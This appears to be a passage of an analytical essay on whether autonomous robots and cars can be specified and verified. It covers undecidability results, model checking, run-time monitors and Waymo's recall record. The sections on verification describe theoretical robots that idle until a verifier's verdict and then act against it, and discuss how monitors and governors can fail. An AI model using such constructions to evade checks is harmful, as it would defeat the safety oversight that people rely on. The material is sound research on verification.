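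They apply this to ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with machine-checked proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to only 55.6 kilobytes, so there was little for people to read. But the statements contained 218 definitions written for these results, and an expert would have to compare each one with the standard meaning. In a specification for street crossing, the definition of "pedestrian" needs the same comparison, but no standard meaning is precise enough to compare it with. The argument shows that human judgement is needed somewhere, not that the judgement will be bad, and reading a page of definitions is far easier than reading a program.

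### Doing without the full description

Defenders of formal rules can accept all this and still argue that a specification covering a tenth of what people want is worth having if it catches faults. Lahiri reports that machine-written conditions on the outputs of Java programs caught one in eight real bugs in a standard collection, including some that an established tool had missed. Twelve of the 29 practitioners in the interviews counted finding bugs, in the code or in the specification, as a success in itself.

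Tests alone also leave many faults undetected. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined repairs to real software that had passed every test in a well-known benchmark. An adversarial auditor wrote new tests and found faults in 26.8% of the repairs. A formal specification solved this problem, but one in structured English did not.

People can also extend a partial specification where it is weakest. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that finds inputs on which candidate programs disagree, then asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The method would suit the crossing rules a robot might learn from the 7 m street. If a car is 4.5 seconds away at 80 km/h, the 5-second rule gives "wait" and the looming rule gives "go". Asking a sensible person settles which is right, without anyone having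 to describe street crossing in general.

The method assumes that somebody knows what the intended behaviour is. A programmer who wants duplicates removed knows which kind of removal is useful, but a car near a crossing has to suit its passengers, the pedestrian and the driver behind, who may want different things. Even the people in Chang and colleagues' study of driving rules, who only had to compare pairs of trajectories, did not always agree. Some of the gap between intention and specification therefore comes from disagreement among people, which can't be removed by writing the specification more carefully.

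Another reply is that hazards are easier to list than good behaviour. Describing considerate driving near a school might take a book, but "don't hit anyone" is short and applies whatever a pedestrian is wearing. Sogokon and colleagues note that collision avoidance is easy to formalize even where the regulations word it differently. Rueß and Burton's version for an automatic emergency brake requires engineers to show that, if *S* is the set of situations known to be safe, braking in any situation in *S* leads to a situation that is also in *S*.

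This is probably the strongest reply, because a list of harms changes much more slowly than a list of situations. But the list still needs a requirement to make progress, or a robot that never moves would satisfy it. The car also has to act before the harm occurs, so it still has to predict who will step out, which brings back the problem of definitions. A list of hazards can also be incomplete. One in Pittsburgh apparently omitted the hazard of blocking a wheelchair user's way out of the road.

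Finally, human drivers get licences without anyone specifying their behaviour in full. Sogokon and colleagues describe the driving examiner as interpreting the Highway Code and watching for violations, so society already accepts an incomplete specification together with a human judge. But the test can be short because the candidate already understands much of what the examiner does. No examiner checks whether a learner would recognize a child in a cardboard box as a child, or expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. An examiner can't assume any of this about a machine, and so learns much less from a test of the same length.

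A driving examiner can judge a learner driver only by watching, but the maker of an autonomous car has the whole program and could try to check it against whatever the specification does contain.

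## Can a robot's compliance be decided from its program?

Suppose a specification requires robots to "always yield to pedestrians at crossings", and everyone agrees on what each word means. A regulator would like a tool that reads any robot's program and determines whether the robot will comply. No such tool can be right about every robot. The proof is short, but it implies much less about any particular robot than people sometimes conclude.

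### Rice's theorem and why robots need their own version

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalized Turing's result about the halting problem. He proved that any property of what programs compute, such as "outputs 0 for every input", is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

The theorem concerns a program's final answers, not how it reaches them. The Alignment Forum's explainer *Rice's theorem* notes that you can tell whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. Checking whether the code contains the word "brake" is just as easy.

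Rice's theorem deals with programs that take an input, compute an answer and stop. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a separate theorem for robots because a robot's program keeps receiving new input, may never end, and has to respond promptly every time. Fox (2024) also warns against applying Rice's theorem directly to machines, and argues that the theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

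In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, a robot repeats one cycle for ever. In each round it reads a situation *s* from its sensors and outputs a behaviour *b*, which may be *nil*, meaning that it does nothing. A round takes at most a fixed number of instructions. The robot's life is then an endless stream of pairs:

(*s*₀, *b*₀) (*s*₁, *b*₁) (*s*₂, *b*₂) …

A property is a set of acceptable streams. A robot has the property if every stream it could produce is in the set.

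The theorem covers properties that are *non-trivial* and *regular*. A property is non-trivial if some robots have it and some don't. It is regular if it meets two conditions about idling:

- A bad stream stays bad if the robot idles for a while first. An hour in the car park doesn't excuse a car that then drives through an occupied crossing.
- If a stream of endless idling is bad, it stays bad after any finite period of activity.

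"Always yields" meets the first condition for the reason given. It also meets the second, because a robot that stays parked away from the road never fails to yield. "Leaves the kerb within 1,000 rounds of being switched on" is not regular, since a robot can leave in round 10, idle for ever afterwards and still comply. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this requirement. A checker with enough time could decide it, because only finitely many sequences of situations fit into 1,000 rounds.

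### A robot that waits for a computation

The proof combines a robot that drives badly with an idle robot, which outputs *nil* in every round but can run a calculation in the background. For any Turing machine *e*, an engineer could build a robot *R*ₑ that works like this:

1. Stay parked away from the road, and in each round simulate a few more steps of *e* running on its own code number.
2. If the simulation halts, start driving, and don't yield to pedestrians.

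If *e* never halts, *R*ₑ never moves, so it always yields. If *e* halts, even after a trillion steps, *R*ₑ eventually pulls out and fails to yield to somebody. An algorithm can produce the program of *R*ₑ from *e*, so a tool that could decide for every robot whether it always yields would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

For requirements that rule out idling, such as "never stop making deliveries", the engineer reverses the construction. An otherwise compliant delivery robot runs the simulation while it works and shuts down permanently if the simulation halts.

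The simulated program can be ordinary. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. A robot that stopped yielding when it found such a number would always yield if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so even a very long test of this robot would find nothing wrong.

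Pérez-Acle also shows that running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but no procedure can eventually confirm every program that never takes one. For a duty such as "every request eventually gets an answer", no procedure can confirm all the compliant programs or all the violations. Someone who has waited an hour to cross may still be let across in the next minute, so the wait doesn't prove a violation. Letting them across doesn't prove compliance either, because another person may arrive later.

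### Testing as well as reading

A regulator could also put the robot on a test track. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's second theorem covers *interactive verifiers*, which have the robot's whole program, present the robot with any finite sequence of situations they choose, and then answer "yes" or "no". If a verifier fails a robot on one test, it must fail that robot on every test it could have chosen. The theorem doesn't assume that the verifier is a computer program, so it covers even a hypothetical verifier that could solve the halting problem. It does assume that the robot can follow the verifier's progress and learn the verdict.

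For the property "always yields", the robot that defeats the verifier stays parked until the verdict arrives. The verdict is wrong either way, because after a "yes" the robot drives out and fails to yield, and after a "no" it stays parked forever and so never fails to yield.

This result is weaker than it looks. The construction doesn't work if the tester keeps the verdict from the robot, although the first theorem still rules out an algorithm that is right about every robot. An examiner who read the program would fail this robot because it contains an instruction to drive badly after passing. Under the theorem, that verdict is a mistake only because the robot never passes and so never drives badly, and rejecting such a robot by mistake does the public no harm.

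An earlier paper, *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), used a similar construction for robots with limited memory. The robot runs the verifier as part of its own program, uses it to check the action it is about to take, and then acts contrary to the verdict. This works only if the verifier is small enough to fit on the robot, and a regulator could run a larger one in a data centre.

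### One robot or every robot

The first theorem depends on unlimited memory, which no real robot or data centre has. The simulation inside *R*ₑ may need any amount of it, so Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that the robots have the full power of Turing machines or can pass the work to an outside computer that does.

The theorem also concerns a tool that has to handle every program in a broad family. It shows that any given checker will fail on some robots, but the robot under examination may not be one of them. Writers on AI safety sometimes draw a stronger conclusion. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the unverifiability of robot ethics among many similar theorems and concludes that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) infers from Rice's theorem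 that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs. But it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is "stay parked" never fails to yield.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about AI systems in general, stressing that the undecidability result applies to "arbitrary" systems. Engineers can still build an unlimited number of systems that are correct by construction if they start from components proved to behave correctly and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen recommend the same approach. As an example from outside the laboratory, engineers have used the proof tool KeYmaera to verify that trains don't collide under the European Train Control System, according to MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), an interview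 with the tool's developer.

The hard cases also seem to be rare unless somebody builds them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, and about 1.6% of them took the forbidden action. Among the programs whose status was known, running each one for 128 steps caught every violation. Robot software isn't random, so this percentage doesn't apply to cars. But the experiment suggests that a maker who wants a checkable program is in a much better position than a regulator who has to judge programs written to evade the check.

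### Finite, but far too large

If a robot's memory and the model of its surroundings are both finite, an automatic method called *model checking* can in principle examine everything that could happen. The engineer supplies a model of the system and a property, often written in temporal logic, and the model checker either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample (Dixon, 2020, *Verifying Autonomous Robots*).

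On the 7 m street, let one step be 2.5 seconds, the time a robot moving at walking pace needs to cross one lane. The robot is at the kerb, in the near lane, in the far lane or across. A car in the far lane is two steps away, one step away, at the crossing point or gone. That makes 16 joint states. Suppose the robot's rule is to set off unless the car is at the crossing point. The model checker finds this counterexample:

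| Step | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the kerb | two steps away |
| 1 | in the near lane | one step away |
| 2 | in the far lane | at the crossing point |

If the car starts only one step away, it passes while the robot is still in the near lane. But if the engineer changes the model to let the driver slow down for a step, the checker finds a collision in that case too.

A realistic model needs many more states. With 100 positions and 10 speeds, each car has 1,000 states, so each extra car multiplies the total by 1,000. This growth is called *state explosion*. The table assumes a checker that examines a billion states a second.

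| Cars | Joint states | Time to examine them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | a millionth of a second |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| 8 | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

These figures leave out the pedestrians and the robot's own memory. A memory of *m* bits has 2ᵐ possible states, so 100 bits, or about 13 bytes, have more than 10³⁰. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some programs with *m* bits of memory. Requiring only that the program behave for its first *T* steps doesn't avoid this problem. A checker can run the program for *T* steps, but no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program.

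*Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (Wareham, 2022) proves that verifying a team of robots is NP-hard, which state explosion alone does not establish. The result holds even for very simple robots that move in step, one square at a time, on a grid, with perfect sensors and identical controllers. Each controller has a single state, so a robot has no memory and reacts only to what it currently senses. The verification problem is just to decide whether any robot in the team ever reaches a certain square.

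In the proof, the robots' positions run through every candidate solution to a 3-SAT puzzle, like the digits of a mileage counter. Another robot checks each candidate and moves to the target square if it solves the puzzle. For a puzzle with 30 variables, 34 robots may go through a billion arrangements before it is clear whether any robot will reach the target square. Wareham also shows that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, no fast method can be right in all but a few cases, or even right with high probability.

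Delivery robots that meet on a street don't form mileage counters, and Wareham says that extra restrictions may make verification tractable. For example, if the team has a deadline that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid, a checker can simulate every step until then.

### Model checking on a small robot

Small models can be checked quickly. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) put a model checker on a wheeled robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The robot drives straight until its laser scanner detects an obstacle. The model checker then looks for a safe sequence of two to four actions, such as turning left and driving on.

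To find the sequence, Chandler and colleagues give the checker the claim that *no* sequence of actions stays safe until the way ahead is clear. A counterexample to that claim is a safe plan, which the robot carries out.

The slowest plan took 22 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond limit. An earlier project that connected a standard model checker to a driving simulator had a delay of about 3 seconds. Checking took only around 20 milliseconds of that, and compiling the model and passing messages took the rest. A car at 50 km/h covers 42 m in 3 seconds and 0.3 m in 22 milliseconds.

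In 45 runs out of a dead end, the robot had no collisions, compared with three for a version that reacted to one obstacle at a time. In two five-minute runs around a small enclosure, it again had none, compared with six for the other version. These are small numbers, but Chandler and colleagues also give informal proofs that the robot can't get stuck turning back and forth in a corner, and that no obstacle enters a safe zone around it while it drives straight.

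Both proofs assume that nothing but the robot moves and that its errors in measuring its own movement stay small. The robot has no destination, and it could in theory still get trapped in other kinds of loop. The first assumption is the more serious problem at the kerb, because a planner that treats a car 50 m away as a fixed object will find the road in front of the robot clear. The experiment shows that a cheap computer can check a few future actions in time to use the answer, but crossing a street requires a model in which the obstacles move and react.

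### Ways round the difficulty, and their price

Engineers can restrict the programs they accept. The eBPF verifier, which checks small extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how often a very crude test rejects safe machines. The test admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. It admitted 72% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47% of those with five. The test would be useless for a car, because a car with no instruction for driving over a crossing can't get through a town.

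Banning loops within a round isn't enough either. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's robots have none, but they can still run the endless simulation using what they remember from one round to the next. Melo and colleagues describe the same problem with neural networks. A standard network always finishes its calculation, so a checker could try every possible input, but when engineers run the network repeatedly as part of an agent, the whole system is no longer guaranteed to finish. Trying every input is also impractical for images. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

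A stricter rule would forbid the robot to remember anything. If it chooses each action based on twenty yes-or-no facts about the present moment, there are only about a million cases, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. But such a robot couldn't take account of a child who has just disappeared behind a parked van.

*Abstraction* keeps the program and simplifies the model. If each car has three possible states ("far", "near" or "at the crossing") instead of 1,000, five cars have 243 joint states instead of 10¹⁵. For a safety requirement, a proof about the simple model also holds for the detailed one if the simple model allows every behavior that the detailed one allows. But the simple model is less precise. Cars 36 m and 68 m away may both count as "near", so the checker can report collisions that would never happen, and the robot then waits when it could go.

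Some abstractions leave out whole parts of the robot. Dixon's approach represents and verifies the layer that makes decisions, not the low-level control of movement. It can show that the robot always decides to stop for a pedestrian it has detected, but not that the brakes will stop it in time.

A *run-time monitor* checks each action just before the robot carries it out, so it doesn't have to predict everything the program might do. Melo and colleagues propose such a filter, which replaces any action that breaks the rules with a default known to be acceptable. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say their theorems rule out an "ethical governor" that keeps robots from acting unethically as they operate. That seems too strong if the governor can block actions, because it only has to judge each proposed action, and the robot gets no chance to do the opposite afterwards.

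The designers give up knowing in advance how often the monitor will step in. They also need a default action that is acceptable in every situation, and stopping is not always acceptable.

A *backup controller* is a better default. The designers write a simple controller, such as one that brakes in a straight line, and prove that it keeps the car safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of situations. The monitor switches to this controller before the car leaves that set. If the switch always works, the car is safe whatever the main program does, so nobody has to verify a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers. Chandler and colleagues cite a project that used verified models of a quadcopter's flight controller to build a monitor that can trigger an emergency landing.

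The handover has to come early. At 50 km/h, the safe-distance formula gives about 35 m for a stationary obstacle, so even a verified braking controller will hit a pedestrian if it takes over only 20 m away. But an early handover causes needless stops, and Uber had switched off the emergency system in its Tempe car to prevent erratic braking. The backup also depends on sensors, so if the car misclassifies a pedestrian as a road sign, neither the monitor nor the backup will respond unless the designers give them a separate way to detect obstacles.

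A monitor with a verified backup looks the most promising of these methods for a car with a learned policy, because the proof doesn't have to cover the policy. Restricting the program may be enough for a delivery robot with a short route and a simple program.

### What practitioners still lack

People who verify autonomous machines professionally mostly worry about problems other than Rice's theorem. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) presents the consensus of a working group of the engineering body IEEE, with members from industry, universities and government. It mentions undecidable properties only in passing.

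One challenge for engineers is to connect proofs about different parts of a machine. To follow the rule "If you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away," a car must perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and operate the brakes. Engineers describe these parts in different terms, such as sensor signals for one and decisions for another. They may be able to verify each part by itself, but they lack good ways to combine the results into a statement about the whole car.

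They also lack methods for deciding what a machine should do once it can no longer meet its requirements. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a vehicle's brakes have weakened. The monitor alone can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Somebody has to specify and verify that fallback.

The hardest task may be recognizing that the model itself is wrong. A car can compare its surroundings with the limits of its operational design domain, but this helps only if the designers described those limits correctly. Leahy and colleagues want methods that distinguish a car outside its limits from a car whose limits were wrong. They suggest that machines might one day update their own verification as conditions change, and add that someone would then have to verify the updating component. Without such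 methods, a mistake in the model can go unnoticed, even when the proof is valid, until the car does something on the road that the model doesn't allow.

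## Can a safety record stand in for a specification?

A regulator can count crashes even if it cannot specify good driving or prove anything about a car's program. If driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same roads, it may not matter much that nobody has defined "pedestrian" or "intends to cross".

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car has the same small probability *r* of failing on each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So after *n* miles without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that *r* is below 3/*n*, a bound statisticians call the *rule of three*. If *r* were higher, the car would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without failing.

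By the rule, a delivery robot that has crossed the 7 m street 3,000 times without being hit could still have a one-in-1,000 chance of being hit on each crossing. A person who took that risk four times a day would be hit, on average, after about eight months.

Deaths on the road are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car did no worse, its makers would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

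In 2016 no company was anywhere near 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million without a human driver, but at least two people had died in 2025 in crashes in which somebody else ran into a Waymo. With two deaths instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper bound is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the recent US rate. Waymo's cars may well be involved in far fewer deaths than that, but they haven't yet driven enough miles to show it.

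All this assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo changes its software often. Suppose a company drives 20 million miles a month and releases a new version every month. Even if a version causes no deaths, its own miles only show that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles. Engineers can carry over evidence from earlier versions if they have good reason to think the new one is no worse, but they can't get that reason from the old miles. Using the same software on freeways or in another city weakens the evidence in a similar way.

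Rates of more common events take far fewer miles to measure. If human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, a company can tell within a month whether a new software version has far fewer. It can therefore collect enough crash data to judge a version's overall injury rate before the software changes again, but not its death rate, or its injury rate in situations that a car seldom meets.

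### Waymo's crash record

The company's latest figures are impressive. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the headline claim, and the Chinese technology site DoNews' *Waymo自动驾驶出租车事故率较人类司机低95%* (2026) gives a breakdown for the 271 million miles, which Waymo drove in five American cities:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
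|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These two numbers imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes over the same distance, or 3.8 per million miles, and that Waymo's cars had about 185, or 0.7 per million miles.

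Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, described the company's method in a journal article covering its first 56.7 million miles (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, 2025). They count crashes regardless of who caused them, including when another driver hits a stationary Waymo. A crash is "serious" if the police suspected a serious injury or somebody died. The human benchmark comes from police reports in the places where Waymo operates, weighted towards the streets its cars use most. In that earlier study, the rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was already 92% below the benchmark.

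Critics question the benchmark most. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but is cautious about the method. Waymo has to report even minor collisions, while many human crashes never reach the police, so Kusano and colleagues raise the human injury rate to compensate. If police miss about a third of injury crashes, removing that correction lowers the 82% to roughly 73%, which is still a large reduction. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raises a different objection: the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat, and is closer to the "careful and competent" driver of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

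The 95% figure is also based on few crashes. If human drivers would have had 60 serious crashes, a 95% reduction means three. A count that small is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

An independent study also found an advantage for Waymo, though a smaller one than the company's analysis did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that Austin was an exception. Still, both analyses find a big advantage, and only a very large error in the benchmark would remove it.

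### Stopping for a school bus, and staying stopped

Austin is also where Waymo's cars repeatedly broke a rule that fits in a sentence: when a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, stop, and don't move until the driver turns the lights off and folds the arm back. In the notation of the earlier yielding rule, this is roughly

`G( bus_signals ∧ can_stop → (¬passing W ¬bus_signals) )`

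The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a driverless Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, 2025). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update and a public notice, and the cars stay on the road.

Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and it had not caused this problem before. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and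 drove on to clear the way.

The software had a rule about staying stopped, but a second rule, sensible in itself, outranked it when the two conflicted. The fault was therefore a wrongly specified rule rather than a missing one. It is unclear from the filing whether an engineer wrote that ranking or the software learned it in training. In either case, the miles Waymo had driven before August were poor evidence about the new release, because the ranking did no harm until the predictions changed.

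Waymo found the fault fairly quickly. The release reached most cars in mid-September, the first known incident was on 22 September, and the company installed a correction on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars during the autumn. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether it would. Waymo refused, saying its fixes had been sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

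They apparently had not been. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five violations after the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the fix failed or what caused the later incidents.

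The public does know a good deal about one of them. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It then sent a prompt to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the board that investigated the Tempe crash, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo, so the other five had human drivers.

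Here the rule seems to have been right but was carried out wrongly, because a person answered a factual question incorrectly. The failure could also be described as a missing rule, since nothing required the car to stay put when the agent's answer conflicted with its camera data. It is unclear from the preliminary account what the cameras had detected. Either way, the earlier correction to the ranking of rules could not have prevented this incident.

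### An officer's hand

In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over a similar fault. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice, a car that has stopped for an officer's hand signals may not stay stopped and could enter the junction without permission. The fault affects software older than a 17 September update, so Waymo had a fix about two months before it filed the recall.

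As with the school buses, the cars stopped as required but broke the rule about when to start again. It is much easier to specify when to stop for an officer than when to start again. A car that waits for an explicit "go" may wait forever if the officer leaves, as it would under the hand-written rule in the earlier section. If designers instead let the car move once the officer is out of view, it could start too early when a passing van hides the officer for a second.

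That could cause this defect, but the published description would also fit a car that misread a second gesture. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what should happen if the car loses sight of whoever is directing traffic, or if that person isn't a police officer and waves it through a red light. The public record doesn't show which of these situations Waymo's engineers had considered, so it doesn't show whether the rule was wrong or the car failed to follow it.

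### Closed lanes

"Don't drive into a closed lane" is an even shorter rule. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a lane. Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributes the entries to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

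Those are different faults. If the software steered between the cones to avoid some other hazard, its rules were in the wrong order. If it didn't recognize the zone, it never applied the rule about closed lanes, so the order of the rules made no difference. The filing attributes the Phoenix cases to a failure of recognition but keeps the "and/or" for the Bay Area. The remedy addressed both faults and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

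*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November alone, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The next day, a Waymo on another Bay Area freeway tried to pass police officers who were weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back, and briefly drove on the shoulder. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce entries into closed lanes (AiSeek, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban*, 2026), but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. It is unclear from news reports whether those three had received the update.

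California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that there had been no collisions or injuries on Highway 101, and said it was working with the state to resume service (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also suspended its other freeway operations, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). At the end of November it still had no other remedy for the closed lanes.

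In effect, Waymo removed freeways from its operational design domain. Defenders of formal rules would recommend this, and it works immediately, whatever the cause of the autumn entries turns out to be. The police manoeuvre may belong in a different category. Hogan was baffled on first encountering one in California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car without knowing any rule about it. Waymo's software may also have had no rule for the manoeuvre, or it may have had one and failed to recognize the situation.

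### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. According to NHTSA's (2026) opening summary of its investigation, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

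Waymo said in a public statement that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car reacted better than a person would have. But the model starts from the moment the child appeared, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there.

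That speed, 27 km/h, is also the highest safe speed in the earlier parked-van example if nobody steps out faster than walking pace. The match is a coincidence, since the real street had different distances. But outside a school at drop-off time, a driver ought to expect children to run.

No one-sentence rule covers this case. The car was surely required not to hit a child, but it may have been unable to meet that requirement by the time the child came into view. If there was a fault, it was probably in whatever determines how much the car slows down beside parked cars near a school, which Waymo has not published. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, and the NTSB opened its own. News reports in November 2026 still mentioned both without giving an outcome.

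### Fewer injuries or fewer breaches?

A defender of the crash record can accept all of these cases and still think the cars should stay on the road. None of the school-bus or closed-lane incidents that Waymo reported involved a collision, and by the company's own comparison its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes. Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that in most of the futures they modelled, allowing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than people would save more lives than waiting until the cars are nearly perfect.

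The same reasoning supports Waymo's refusal in Austin. Suppose the company had stopped driving there during school runs, and human drivers had covered the missing 100,000 miles a month. At the rates implied by Waymo's figures, this would have caused about 0.3 more injury crashes a month. A pause that prevented five illegal passes a month would have reduced injuries only if more than one pass in 16 hurt somebody. These assumptions are generous to Waymo, since its advantage may be smaller in Austin, but the share of passes that hurt somebody is probably far below one in 16. Waymo's safety board seems to have reasoned similarly, since it looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall.

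People who give more weight to rules object that nobody is allowed to make this trade. A driver who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket, even after 20 years without a crash. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen want the definition of safety to include legal and ethical constraints as well as risk. The benefits and dangers may also fall on different people. The reduction in crashes mostly helps people who travel in or near ordinary traffic, while the rule violations endanger schoolchildren and road workers.

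Some rules are also valuable because nearly everyone follows them. A worker can stand in a closed lane, and a child can walk in front of a bus, only because they can count on cars not coming. One company's cars also share mistakes. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually doesn't. But seven Waymos drove through the cones in one day, and all 3,067 cars in the first recall had the same wrong ranking.

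Even someone who cares only about injuries has a reason to count breaches, because they come much sooner. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hits a child (an invented figure), a regulator who waits for injuries will learn of the fault after about 10,000 passes. Waymo's engineers found the wrong ranking in October 2025 by investigating a rise in illegal passes, not a collision. But recognizing those passes as faults required a rule to compare them with, and a crash rate doesn't contain one. This seems to be the main reason a safety record can't replace a specification, however good the record is. Waymo's record shows rather convincingly that its fleet has caused fewer injuries overall than human drivers would have over the same miles, but it can't show what a car will do at the next school bus.

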